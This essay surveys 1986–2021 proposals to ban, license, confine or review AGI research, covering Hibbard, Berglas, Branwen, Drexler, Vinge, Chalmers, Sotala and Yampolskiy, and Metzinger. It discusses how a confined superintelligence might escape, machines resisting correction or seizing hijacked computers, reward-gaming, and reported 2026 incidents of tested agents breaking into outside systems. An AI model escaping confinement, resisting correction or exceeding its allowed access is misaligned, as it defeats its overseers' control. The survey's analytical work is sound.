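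The largest gap was the reward. Yudkowsky objected that a machine rewarded for signs of human happiness could fill the world with tiny smiling mannequins, as Hibbard quoted him on 30 May. Worse, the machine would seem to work perfectly until it was strong enough to replace people. In 2005 Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would surely be better than people at telling a human from a doll, and that it should keep relearning the difference. The first part of his answer misses the point, because a machine may be able to tell a doll from a person and still make dolls if seeing them increases its reward. Relearning helps only if something keeps correcting the reward towards what people meant, and the machine might resist correction. An inspector would therefore have certified a machine that might kill everyone, as long as it had exactly the reward the law required.

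Yudkowsky later opened an essay, *Magical Categories*, by quoting Hibbard's 2001 design. In 2012, according to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's list of his own writings, he published a note, "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column", won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best paper on AGI safety at a conference, and became a research associate of the institute, which he had earlier accused of contempt for democracy.

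### Berglas and the evolution of selfish machines

The software engineer Anthony Berglas did not think any law about values could work, because he expected evolution to undo it. His paper *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008, revised until 2012) starts with the origins of human kindness. He argues that people love their children because ancestors who did so had more grandchildren, and that they help their neighbours because tribes whose members help each other survive.

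Berglas argued that an AI would have no children to look after, because it could copy itself. If it wanted more computing power, it could take over another computer and replace whatever program was running there. AIs that failed to protect themselves would disappear, and the strongest of the survivors would end up controlling the world. Berglas saw no reason for such an AI to spend even 1% of the world's resources on people, and pointed out that no other human-like species is still alive.

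De Garis had also argued that selection for survival would erode a machine's regard for people. Berglas's version of the argument has a similar weakness, because people do much of the selecting as long as they own the computers. They will delete programs that harm them and copy ones that help, much as breeders do with dogs. Selection favours selfish programs only once programs can seize computers. Berglas thought this would be easy, since criminals already controlled large networks of other people's machines.

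He also liked to say that the AI that is good at world domination will be good at world domination. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show that any such AI will exist. His two better reasons for expecting one don't depend on evolution. He argued that power helps with almost any goal, and that politicians, companies and armies would deliberately use AI to beat their rivals.

Berglas dismissed Yudkowsky's friendly AI as probably wishful thinking, because there was "nothing in it for the AI". This assumes that the machine already has selfish interests. If its designers had succeeded in making it friendly, it would want to help people.

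Berglas feared that success at building AI might come suddenly. The human genome fits on a compact disc, so he started with 700 megabytes. He assumed that 1.5% of it encodes genes, that 10% of those genes concern intelligence, and that 1% of that portion differs between humans and chimpanzees. This left about 0.01 megabytes, so he suggested that a few clever insights might be enough to build AI. But a short program can still be very hard to find. There are about 2^84,000 different files of that size, and evolution took millions of years to get from an ape to a person.

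### A computer from 1990

Berglas was pessimistic about stopping AGI research. In his paper, he compared preventing people from building intelligent computers to stopping the spread of knowledge, because once the technology was close, a small team of programmers anywhere could finish it. He is nonetheless sometimes remembered as wanting to outlaw the research, and Sotala and Yampolskiy list a ban among his proposals, along with hardware limits. He noted that limits on hardware need not prevent research into friendly AI and would give it more time.

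Berglas proposed a moratorium on faster computers to limit the processing power available to any AI. Nobody can make a fast processor in a garage, because it takes very pure silicon, extremely precise machinery and large teams of specialists. He compared the moratorium to the control of nuclear fuel. Building a crude atomic bomb is relatively easy with enough plutonium, he wrote, but making the plutonium is much harder, and "that is why we are alive today". He added that if somebody invented a safe, cheap car that ran on plutonium, people would still refuse to have plutonium scattered throughout society.

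A moratorium might have come too late. Berglas estimated that understanding speech takes well over 0.01% of the brain, and ordinary computers could already do it almost as well as people. A machine ten thousand times as fast as a desktop computer would therefore probably match the whole brain, and engineers could soon build one. So he thought governments should ideally reduce the power of new processors and destroy existing ones.

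His example of a harmless computer had a 10-megahertz processor and one megabyte of memory, roughly what an office machine had in 1990. He said it was a thousand times weaker than computers of the time but would run almost every useful application except games with elaborate graphics.

Berglas was right about typing letters and adding up accounts, which people did perfectly well in 1990. But he put an ordinary computer's memory at two gigabytes, two thousand times his limit of one megabyte. A full-colour image on a common screen of 2008, 1,024 by 768 pixels, takes up about 2.4 megabytes, so a legal computer could not have held one in memory. One megabyte holds about a minute of compressed music. Windows Vista needed at least 512 megabytes and the iPhone had 128, so the limit would have outlawed most smartphones too. By Berglas's ratio, a company running a search engine would have needed a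 thousand legal machines to replace each server. He may have minded these losses less than most people would, since his bibliography lists another of his essays in which he says he concludes that people do not really need computers at all.

The cap also seems unlikely to have worked. If ten thousand desktops of 2008 matched a brain, so would ten million of the capped machines, and the world had roughly a billion personal computers. Slow connections would have made it hard to combine them, but a government or a large company could have wired its own together. Berglas worried about supercomputers and hijacked networks, but his rule limited only the speed of each chip and, unlike Hibbard's certificates, did not address how many chips anyone could connect.

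Berglas wrote that slow hardware rarely held back AI research, and that the real obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the software. If so, forbidding faster chips alone would not have delayed AGI much, which is why he needed the far more drastic step of destroying existing chips.

Sotala and Yampolskiy report in a footnote that Berglas told them he no longer believed it possible to restrict hardware effectively, or to prevent AGI in any other way. They do not give his reasons. Berglas had already written that existing hardware "may have already pushed us over the line".

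### The chip factories

Berglas had briefly mentioned that chips are hard to make. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who cited him, collected figures on the difficulty. *Slowing Moore's Law* (Branwen, 2012) argued that governments could slow the growth of computing power by regulating the factories that make the most advanced chips.

There were very few advanced chip factories. Fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips, and many famous firms only designed them. About 20 manufacturers could make chips with features 130 nanometres wide, an old standard, but only five could make them at 20 to 22 nanometres. An advanced factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and Intel expected to spend more than $10 billion on one it had just begun. For comparison, the Manhattan Project cost $25 to $30 billion in 2012 money. Such factories would be hard to hide, since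 one used 55 to 65 megawatts of electricity and the pipes for purified water could run to 40 miles or more.

Branwen anticipated the objection that regulation would just drive production into many small workshops. He thought this very unlikely, because chips are cheap only when a huge plant makes them in huge numbers. If it did happen, chips would cost more and progress would slow, which is what the regulator wanted. He answered those who saw Moore's Law as unstoppable by saying that no one had ever tried to stop it, and that governments had subsidised it for 60 years.

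All this makes a good case that governments could control the factories, but it is less clear that they would. Countries with factories earned a great deal from them, and a country left out of the agreement would have had a strong reason to build its own, openly and with state money. Branwen also acknowledged that slower economic growth kills people and that a limit would hurt poor countries badly. He did not argue that anyone should impose a limit.

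Branwen's main target was brain emulation, not AGI. Emulation means copying a human brain in software, which he thought would need between 10^18 and 10^43 operations a second. An AGI that programmers designed from scratch might need far less, so slower chips would make AGI more likely to arrive before emulation. Someone who feared AGI most could support the same limits only if AGI also turned out to need a great deal of hardware.

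### Designs, researchers and chips

These proposals, together with the ban on research that critics read into Joy and Berglas, leave a government three things it might limit.

| Limit on | Who must comply | What outsiders can see | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs | Anyone who builds a powerful learning machine | The computer, but not easily what the machine values | Designs the rule excludes, including any safer ones |
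| Research | Every capable researcher in every country | Publications, hiring and large purchases | Useful AI that depends on the same discoveries, and some safety research |
| Hardware | A few chip makers and their governments; under Berglas's plan, every computer owner | Factories, machinery and electricity use | Faster computers for every purpose |

A rule about designs addresses the actual danger and would let people keep the benefits of AI, but it requires knowing what a safe machine would look like, and nobody knew that. A ban on research can be written without that knowledge, but it requires the cooperation of thousands of people whom officials can barely observe, any one of whom might finish the work in private. Chips are the easiest thing to inspect because they come from only a few suppliers, which later made export controls on AI chips possible. But almost everyone who uses a fast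 chip uses it for something other than AGI research, so a limit on hardware mostly burdens people who have no part in the danger.

Hibbard's draft reduced that burden by using computing power only to decide which projects to inspect. He would have left everyone free to own a chip of 10^11 operations a second, many times faster than a desktop computer of 2003. The threshold would be hard to keep in the right place. A supercomputer first passed 10^15 operations a second in 2008, and wider use of such machines would have brought more and more requests for exemptions. Meanwhile, better software would let smaller machines do the same work. If those machines became able to run AGI, officials would have to lower the limit, and might eventually have to restrict desktop computers, as Berglas had proposed.

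## Confinement as a substitute for a ban, 1986–2014

Confinement affects only the people who build the dangerous machine, whereas Berglas's limit on hardware would have affected almost everyone who owned a computer. The builders can keep working on the machine as long as they keep it cut off from the outside world. The idea goes back at least to *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book by the engineer Eric Drexler that popularized nanotechnology. Drexler also considered four ways of stopping research on nanotechnology and AI in the book, and rejected all of them.

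### Four ways to stop, and why Drexler rejected them

Weizenbaum had wanted researchers to refuse to do dangerous work. Drexler remarked that most people would refuse, since they are not researchers, but that the rest would continue.

Campaigners could win a national ban on the research only where the public holds power, so their greatest possible success would hand the lead to a more repressive state. Drexler thought the case for giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally was stronger, because an enemy cannot use them to occupy a country or govern its people. He expected a state with advanced AI or nanotechnology to be able to seize and rule even "a nation of Gandhis".

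A worldwide ban seemed more promising to him, but he could not see where it would begin. Ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps, each with medical, military or economic benefits, so negotiators would have no natural place to stop. And no one could be sure that "some hacker in a basement" was not close to a breakthrough. The remaining option was force, which would require one power to conquer and occupy its nuclear-armed rivals. The rest of the world would then have to trust the conqueror to give up the research itself and keep watch forever.

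Drexler published this argument three years before de Garis wrote about artilects and 14 years before Joy's essay, and it contains much of what Joy's critics later said. It is strongest against a permanent ban. Drexler wanted "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to hold off particular threats until people had prepared for them, and he thought activist pressure would be essential in guiding research. But he did not explain how officials who could not tell where to stop AI research would know where to slow it down.

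### Invent freely, release carefully

For nanotechnology, Drexler proposed restricting release rather than research. Researchers could use sealed laboratories about the size of a thumb to design and test anything they liked, including machines that copy themselves without limit. Only information could leave the laboratory. After a public review of a design's safety, other machines could make it for use outside.

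Much of the sealed laboratory's appeal was that researchers could work without prior approval. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* praises it for allowing "nearly free experimentation" without the need to consult "a cumbersome committee". It also illustrates the margin of safety by comparing a wall one centimetre thick around a device a thousandth of a millimetre across to a wall kilometres thick around a person.

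Confinement has the same attractions for AI. Kurzweil feared that a ban would end medical research, but that research could continue under confinement. Confinement also requires no government action. Hibbard's proposal needed a new agency and a mass movement to create it, and Gubrud's needed treaties among rivals, but a single laboratory can decide at any time to confine its own machine. If the confinement holds, researchers can study a real system before anyone depends on it, which teaches them more than arguing about a hypothetical one.

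Drexler's reasons for confidence apply less easily to AGI. He thought that containing simple self-copying machines would be "no great challenge" because they would have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape. He worried more about theft, because thieves would be intelligent opponents. An AGI might itself be an intelligent opponent, held inside the laboratory. Drexler's laboratories could also safely let information out, because the danger lay in the devices, but an AGI's main product would be information, and its owners could be harmed by acting on it.

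For AI itself, the same chapter relies more on having many systems check one another. Drexler was optimistic about the systems' character, writing that machines that think a million times faster than people "will have more time for second thoughts".

### Vinge's objection

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge used the same factor of a million to reach the opposite conclusion, that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He credited Drexler with the idea that people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and then use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being a prisoner whose masters thought a million times more slowly. At that ratio, the prisoner would have 114 years to think during a one-hour meeting of the masters.

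Speed helps a machine pursue any goal it has. Drexler imagined a machine with something like a conscience, while Vinge imagined one trying to escape. Confinement matters most when the designers have failed to give the machine good values, so defenders of confinement have to answer Vinge's case.

Vinge also considered building rules into the machine's mind, as Asimov had imagined. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and human competition would then favour the more dangerous machines. He rejected bans for the same reason. Even if every government were terrified of superhuman machines, he wrote, progress would continue, and a law against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

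Vinge concluded that neither prevention nor confinement would work, so he hoped for a different route to superhuman intelligence, one that included humans. He wanted more work on combining people with computers, for example by letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. He did not ask anyone to cut funding for AI.

His argument against physical barriers assumes that the machine is already superhuman. It applies much less to a machine with roughly human ability and speed, and later writers thought confinement was worth trying for machines at or below that level.

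### Buying time

The philosopher David Chalmers discussed confinement in 2010 under the name "leakproof singularity". As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it, people would create AIs inside simulated worlds and watch how they behaved before deciding whether to let them affect the real one. Chalmers pointed out that a perfectly sealed system would be useless, because people must observe a system to get anything from it, and observing it lets it affect them. He thought a machine far more intelligent than people would almost certainly get out if it wanted to. He still recommended the approach for early systems because he considered it safer than starting them off with bodies in the physical world.

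Two years later, Yampolskiy tried to define the problem formally as restricting an AGI to an environment from which it cannot communicate without authorisation. This definition makes the policy question plain, because whoever gives the authorisation has an employer, a budget and competitors.

In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy found a near-consensus that outside constraints on an AGI "might buy time" while the machines are less advanced, but are useless against truly superintelligent ones. They still thought confinement had value as a first line of defence. They suggested developing cheap, ready-made confinement software for teams that produced an AGI unexpectedly and had spent little on security. Such a team's machine might still be limited enough for simple measures to hold it.

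Confinement software would cover a gap in the proposals for regulation. Hibbard's inspectors would have looked for large computers, and a team that did not know it was close to AGI would have had no reason to apply for a licence. Software the team had already installed might help even if no official knew of the project.

But Sotala and Yampolskiy were "somewhat cautious" in recommending it. They feared that a team that ran the basic software would feel it had done its duty and look no further. They also noted that confinement works much less reliably on a machine whose designers did not plan for it, as would be the case for the team they wanted to help.

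The value of the extra time gained through confinement depends on how everyone uses it. Drexler wanted to use it to build defences, and someone who favoured differential progress could use it for safety research. But while a careful developer studies a confined machine, a careless one can catch up. Drexler recognised this risk and wrote that the democracies needed a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", because people who thought they were losing the race might panic. A country that wants such a lead has to race for it, and its rivals have the same incentive.

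### Why owners would loosen the limits

An AGI that nobody can consult is useless to the people who paid for it. Each freedom it is given makes it more useful but less safe, and the owner gets most of the benefit while everyone shares the risk. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected owners to loosen the confinement, based on evidence from much simpler machines.

Trading programs already bought and sold shares within fractions of a second, so a firm that made a person approve every trade would have lost to firms that did not. Operators of some missile defence systems had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. The US military was aiming to move people from "in the loop", where they must order each potentially lethal action, to "on the loop", where they supervise and step in if something goes wrong. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected the same shift wherever opponents compete for high stakes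 and have to act quickly.

Desperate people would have even less reason to wait. The economist James Miller argued that someone who was dying or losing a war might rationally free a dangerous AGI if they cared mostly about surviving and thought there was a small chance it would help. Other owners might free one because they believed an advanced mind deserved liberty.

Owners could also give up control while keeping every barrier in place. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe APACHE, a program that advised doctors. Some writers had worried that as hospitals came to trust it, doctors would follow its recommendations automatically and find them increasingly hard to challenge. Officials who always follow a machine's recommendations can also avoid blame when things go wrong. A confined AGI that only gave advice could end up running any institution that always took it. Confinement cannot prevent this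 drift into dependence, which Kaczynski also described, because people carry out the machine's decisions themselves.

These pressures can be resisted. Companies accept expensive precautions in nuclear power stations and in laboratories that handle deadly germs, largely because regulators require their competitors to take them too.

In 2026, AI agents being tested at several companies got into outside computer systems, as the evaluation group METR reported in August and the AI company Anthropic reported in September in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents". This is a problem for the early consensus because these agents were far weaker than the superintelligence Vinge had in mind, and confinement was supposed to work on weaker systems. The incidents also support the survey's warning about false security, since developers meant to keep their agents within limits and failed.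 They do not settle whether anyone could confine a superintelligence. A list of failures also does not show how often such limits work, and companies that cannot reliably confine their systems may still be safer for trying. The incidents are a reason to doubt that confinement can replace a ban, but they do not make a ban easier to enforce.

### Every laboratory or none

Even perfect confinement protects the world only from the machines that people confine. If 20 laboratories can each build a dangerous AGI, and each independently has a 95% chance of confining it properly, the chance that all 20 do so is about 36%. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought universal adoption unlikely for the reason Vinge had given, that an unconfined machine would serve its owners better. They also cited Miller's point that the more developers there are, the more risks each will take, on the reasoning that somebody else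 will take them first.

Governments would therefore have to make the careless developers comply, so confinement would lose the advantage of requiring no government action. Officials would have to find and inspect every project capable of producing an AGI and punish those that broke the rules. They would face the difficulties Drexler had raised against a ban, including that nobody can see software and that the technology has no clear threshold at which the rules should start to apply.

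A law that required confinement would still be easier to pass than a ban. Researchers could keep their jobs and companies could hope for profits, so both would have less reason to fight it or move abroad. Governments already have roughly this rule for the most dangerous germs, which scientists may study only in special laboratories. An AI developer with nothing to hide might even welcome such a law, since every other developer would have to follow it too.

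But the comparison with germs fails as the machines improve, because AGI research aims to make machines more capable, while scientific progress does not make a germ better at escaping a laboratory. If outside constraints are useless against a superintelligence, a law requiring confinement stops protecting anyone once machines reach some level of ability. Before then, people would have to know how to build a machine that is safe without confinement, or agree not to build one that capable.

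Confinement can therefore postpone the argument about a ban, but it cannot replace a ban indefinitely. The delay could be valuable if safety research went well in the meantime. Yampolskiy did not rely on confinement alone, and by then he was also arguing that committees should be able to refuse permission for some AGI research.

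## Treating AGI research like experiments on human subjects, 2011–2014

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought that people who wanted to build AGI should need approval similar to that required for research on human subjects. Most American universities already had committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs), to approve such research. A psychologist who wants to give volunteers mild electric shocks, for example, must first persuade an IRB that the risk is justified. Yampolskiy set out the idea with Joshua Fox in a 2012 paper, which expanded a 2011 conference paper, and again in a 2013 blog post.

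### The argument and the board

The argument starts from rules that most scientists already accept. Governments ban or restrict some medical and psychological experiments because they may harm participants, and restrict some experiments on animals. They also limit work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which could kill people not involved in the research.

Yampolskiy and Fox argue that AGI research is dangerous both to people and to the AGI itself. An AGI that could solve any kind of problem and improve itself might outcompete people for the resources they need to live. It might also be able to feel pain, especially if its makers modelled it on the human mind, and many experiments on it would then be cruel. They conclude that society should restrict such research as it restricts other dangerous work.

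Any project that might produce an AGI should be reviewed because it could endanger humanity, whether or not the machine would be conscious. The possibility of suffering justifies reviewing even projects that could not threaten anyone, such as simulating an animal mind on a single computer. Review does not require proof that harm will occur. Psychologists have to apply for approval because an experiment might hurt someone, and the committee then considers how likely that is.

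Yampolskiy and Fox wanted a board of AI experts, trained in the new ethical questions, to read each research proposal and decide whether it involved only narrow AI or might lead to full AGI. Narrow projects, such as programs that sort mail or check spelling, could go ahead. Projects that might lead to AGI would face restrictions ranging from supervision and funding limits to a partial or complete ban. The board would encourage research on making AGI safe, unless its risks outweighed its benefits.

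Yampolskiy also wanted experts to review the questions people put to a confined AGI. He would allow only questions with a fixed set of answers that people could check without the machine's help. For example, a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each needing three years of work, could ask which to try first. A wrong answer would delay the cure by three years, but the machine could not have hidden a trap in a cure that people had designed themselves. Yampolskiy and Fox acknowledged that such a review would not guarantee safety against a machine cleverer than the reviewers.

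The proposal for research boards takes up one paragraph of the 2012 paper. It does not specify who would appoint the members, whether companies would have to apply, or how a board would choose between supervising a project and banning it. In *Regulation and AI Risk*, LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on the subject, Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell complain that several people who wanted to regulate AI research had been vague about the details.

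Others had suggested related bodies. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a law requiring a federal board to review scientific projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. The lawyer Grant Wilson proposed a treaty under which experts would decide whether AGI, or some other technology, had reached a "reasonable level of concern". If it had, the governments that had signed would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit the research. Wilson's treaty offered a way to make a committee's decision bind researchers in another country, a problem Yampolskiy and Fox had left open.

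### Unethical, or unethical without precautions

In the 2013 post, Yampolskiy wrote that AGI research "should be considered unethical", which, taken literally, condemns even careful researchers. The 2012 paper applies that judgement only to AGI research "without careful safety design in advance", so researchers can see what they would have to do to get approval.

The post is less absolute than that sentence. Yampolskiy exempted work on safety and control, and he wanted to restrict research that might lead to "uncontrolled" AGI, which suggests he would have judged a controllable machine differently. But he mentioned only funding restrictions and bans, leaving out supervision, the mildest measure in the 2012 paper.

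The post seems to consist largely of older material, so it may not show that his views hardened between 2012 and 2013. It repeats passages from Yampolskiy's *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), which he had presented at a conference in October 2011. One describes a machine that is ordered to make everyone happy and does so by giving everyone a lobotomy. The stricter wording may therefore be the earlier one, and the condition about safety design may have come from the collaboration with Fox. Even when writing alone, he asked researchers to work on safety rather than simply stop. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, the 2011 paper that he and Fox expanded, he challenged scientists to develop machines that could prove they were safe even while repeatedly improving themselves.

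The importance of the condition depends on whether anyone could meet it. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted a machine's safety to be mathematically provable if possible, but they knew of a serious obstacle. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true. A machine designing its successor would need to verify that the successor's proofs could be trusted, and the theorem seems to rule this out if the successor reasons by the same rules. They wrote that nobody yet knew how to prove that a machine would keep its goals as it changed.

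A board that demanded such a proof in 2012 would have had to reject every AGI project, which is nearly the position in the blog post. The paper gives no weaker standard for "careful" that a board could have applied instead. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection to Hibbard in 2003, when he doubted that officials could tell a safe design from a dangerous one. Yampolskiy and Fox would have given the decision to experts, but the experts did not know how to make that distinction either.

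### Where review boards came from

The American system grew out of abuses. From 1932 to 1972, government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, tracked syphilis in hundreds of Black men without treating them. In 1966 the anaesthetist Henry Beecher described many other experiments that had put patients at undue risk, often without telling them. Congress responded to the Tuskegee revelations with the National Research Act of July 1974, which created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. In *The Belmont Report* (1979), the commission set out three principles for judging research: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

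Federal agencies turned the principles into a shared set of regulations, the Common Rule, in 1991. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) reports 11,913 registered boards as of September 2019.

The US Department of Health and Human Services gives the current rules in *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A review board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members may not vote on projects in which they have a conflict of interest. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. If it rejects a study, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. It must usually review riskier studies again at least once a year.

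Yampolskiy and Fox admitted that these boards have "limited formal enforcement power", but argued that the boards had still managed to regulate experiments. They did not discuss why. Much of the boards' power comes from federal funding, since agencies will not pay for a study on human subjects unless the institution certifies that a board has approved it. Drug companies also have to comply, because they need a regulator's permission to sell their products. A company building an AGI with its own money would have needed neither federal funding nor a regulator's permission to sell it.

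The board that Yampolskiy and Fox proposed would also have lacked one of the IRB's safeguards, its outside members. They wanted a team of AI experts and did not mention outsiders. The experts would have been judging their own field, and their careers might have depended on its growth.

### People outside the experiment

IRBs protect people who take part in a study. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living person whom a researcher studies by interacting with them or by using private information that identifies them. Before the study begins, the researcher normally has to tell subjects the risks and get their consent, and subjects can leave at any time.

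An AGI project might endanger everyone on Earth without having a single subject in this sense. Yampolskiy could reply that this makes the project worse, since volunteers at least have a choice. But IRBs usually protect subjects by requiring their consent, and if AGI researchers needed the consent of everyone they might endanger, one refusal would stop them. The same rule would stop nuclear power stations and most research on infectious diseases. Governments usually settle such questions on behalf of people who cannot all be asked, and a university committee has no comparable authority.

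The Common Rule also requires boards to ignore the "possible long-range effects" of using what a study discovers, for example on public policy. The version in force in 2012 contained the same instruction. This is sensible, because otherwise a board could block a sound study of crime or intelligence because its members disliked what politicians might do with the results. But it also excludes much of what worried Yampolskiy. Most AI projects in 2012 could not have hurt anyone directly, and the danger was that other people would use the results to build something more powerful.

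The exclusion does not cover every danger from AGI. If a machine escaped during an experiment, any damage it did would come from the experiment, not from later use of the knowledge. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, recommended in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that IRBs consider direct risks to people outside a study. For example, a patient in a gene therapy trial might pass on the virus that carries the new genes. The government had long accepted some responsibility for such harm. From 1975 it compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis as a result of the Tuskegee study.

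SACHRP wanted boards to consider how likely, serious and foreseeable a harm was, and how directly the research would cause it. The harm from an AGI's escape would be direct and extremely serious. But SACHRP regarded a harm as unforeseeable if it had never happened before and nobody could predict it from similar experience, so a sceptical board could have rejected Yampolskiy's warning.

Australia's national guidelines come closer to what he needed. Under them, committees that review transplants of animal organs into people should consider risks to the general public, including a possible catastrophe if a new disease spreads from an animal to humans. These committees have to weigh unknown risks to people who never agreed to take them, but they at least know that diseases have crossed from animals to people many times.

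### The biologists' example

Yampolskiy and Fox made a better comparison in the same paper, to research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some of these experiments, and in 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming them. They matched the safety measures to the risk of each experiment and ruled out some experiments altogether, such as cloning genes from highly dangerous germs. Yampolskiy and Fox wrote that scientists had mostly followed the guidelines, although breaking them could have given them an advantage over their rivals.

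This precedent fits AGI better than the IRB does, because the biologists were worried about the public rather than volunteers. American institutions now have biosafety committees for this kind of research, and Jordan, a specialist in public administration at Virginia Tech, thought they were the best model for reviewing AI. She proposed sorting AI systems into four risk groups, as biologists sort germs. The lowest group would include a program that adjusts a video game to the player's skill. Local committees would send the riskiest projects to a federal committee.

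However, Jordan's committee would have been of limited use to Yampolskiy. She did not want it to judge the overall value of AI research or to oversee basic research "only provisionally related to AI in a hypothetical future". In 2012, a lot of research relevant to AGI could have fit that description and escaped review.

Biologists could also learn from experiments how dangerous their work was, for example by testing whether a modified bacterium survived outside the laboratory. Governments relaxed the recombinant DNA guidelines as the evidence became more reassuring. An AI board could learn from tests on weak systems, but their good behaviour would not show how a much stronger system would behave. The recombinant DNA guidelines were also easier to enforce because many researchers depended on government grants.

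### A proposal from 2012

A 2012 project at the University of Toronto shows how the board might have worked. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network, AlexNet, to recognise objects in photographs. It had about 60 million adjustable numbers and learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the pictures, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

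Even if the three had needed approval before they started, an American IRB would not have received the proposal, because the work took place in Canada. An ordinary American IRB that did receive it would have had almost nothing to review, since the pictures came from the internet and the researchers did not have to interact with anyone in them. It would also have had to ignore what other people might later do with the method.

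Yampolskiy's experts would have asked whether the project was narrow AI or might lead to AGI. A program that labels photographs looks clearly narrow. Yampolskiy's example of harmless AI was mail sorting, and the same kind of neural network had been reading handwritten postcodes since about 1990. The board would probably have approved the project without much discussion.

In hindsight, AlexNet helped lead towards more general AI. Because of its success, researchers and companies put far more money and computing power into neural networks, the technology behind the general-purpose language models of the 2020s. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, whose stated aim is to build AGI. But experts in 2012 had little reason to expect this, and many thought neural networks were only one of several promising methods.

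A stricter board might have caught AlexNet by treating every advance in machine learning as a possible step towards AGI, but it would also have restricted a lot of harmless work. Suppose a board receives 1,000 proposals a year, one of which would contribute a lot to AGI, and classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will probably catch the important one, but it will also restrict about 50 that would have made little difference. Real experts would be unlikely to do so well, because they would have to predict what other people would build on the results over many years.

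The best defence of the board is that it would not have to make the whole prediction at once. If researchers had to apply again for each larger or more general system, the board could approve AlexNet, which was itself harmless, and still refuse one of its successors. IRBs handle long studies in roughly this way. But progress comes in small steps, so the board may never find an obvious place to stop. Drexler saw the same problem with a worldwide ban.

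Some projects would have been easy to classify because their founders stated their aims. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, aimed to build general intelligence. But a board for American universities would have had no power over a private British company. A rule that depended on declared aims would also have encouraged other companies to keep quiet about theirs.

### Objections on LessWrong

The LessWrong post *Three new papers on AI risk* announced the 2012 paper and two others. It reprinted the paper's abstract, which describes a new science of safety engineering but does not mention review boards, the paper's proposed way to ban research.

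One commenter who had read further asked who would run the boards and, since they would have a lot of power, who would make sure they were trustworthy. He also wrote that putting barriers in front of researchers seemed a good way to ensure that others got the technology first. Nobody in the thread answered him. Other readers asked where the papers would appear, and one wondered whether "Roman Yampolskiy" was a playful pseudonym for Eliezer Yudkowsky.

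The objection about losing the race is strong if only one country has boards and its researchers are more careful than their rivals. It is weaker if nobody knows how to control an AGI, because being first is then no benefit, and a board that slows even some of the competitors may give everyone more time. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much difference the builder's caution makes. Neither the comment nor the paper includes an estimate of this.

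The paper comes closest to a reply in Yampolskiy and Fox's remark about biologists keeping to the Asilomar rules. But a biologist who broke the rules stood to gain a publication or a prize, while a government that secretly built an AGI might gain a decisive military advantage. Yampolskiy had written in his paper on the singularity paradox that enforcing laws against dangerous technology "will not be trivial" unless society adopted an Amish-like way of life. The LessWrong encyclopedia likewise said that regulation would have to be global to work, and cited the legal scholar John McGinnis, who preferred government funding for research into safe AGI to attempts at regulation.

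The IRB rules partly addressed the commenter's question about trust, since they require outside members, written reasons and a chance to respond. Yampolskiy and Fox could have adopted all of these safeguards, but the safeguards would not have been enough for a board that decided who could build the most powerful technology in the world. Companies would have tried hard to get sympathetic people appointed, and a member with links to one company could have delayed its rivals. IRBs seldom face such pressure, because less depends on any single decision.

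Another comment in the thread was about Yampolskiy and Fox's proposal that engineers build AGIs that could not suffer and did not want freedom, so that nobody would have to give them rights. The commenter replied that some people would want to become superintelligences and would not give up their rights to do so. He thought it naive to expect that people could prevent a movement for machine rights just by not making machines humanlike.

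### Metzinger and machines that suffer

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger had already called for a ban on some AI research to protect the machines themselves. In *Being No One* (2003), he argued that scientists should not try to create, or even risk creating, artificial systems with a conscious sense of self. He expected the first such machines to be badly flawed, because their makers would not understand what they were doing. He compared them to infants deliberately engineered to have severe mental disabilities. No ethics committee would approve such an experiment on infants, but the machines would have nobody to represent them.

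The comparison with IRBs best fits the part of Yampolskiy's argument about machines that could suffer. Such a machine would be the subject of the experiment and, like an infant, could not give consent. The Common Rule would still not protect it, because the rule requires a human subject to be a living person. Jordan suggested that committees should include people to represent AI systems, as vets do for laboratory animals, and perhaps eventually include AI systems themselves.

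In 2021 Metzinger developed his argument into a demand for a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He thought a system could suffer only if it was conscious, had a model of itself, and had negative states it experienced as its own and could not recognize as representations. Because people can copy software, one mistake might produce suffering in an enormous number of machines. He wanted researchers to study these conditions during the moratorium, so that governments could use the findings to narrow it, extend it or end it early.

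Metzinger's moratorium and a ban on AGI would stop different projects. He would have banned even a small conscious program that had no useful abilities and was harmless to people, but his argument about suffering gives no reason to forbid an AGI without consciousness, even one that could be extremely dangerous. The two proposals overlap only to the extent that general intelligence brings consciousness with it, and nobody knows whether it does.

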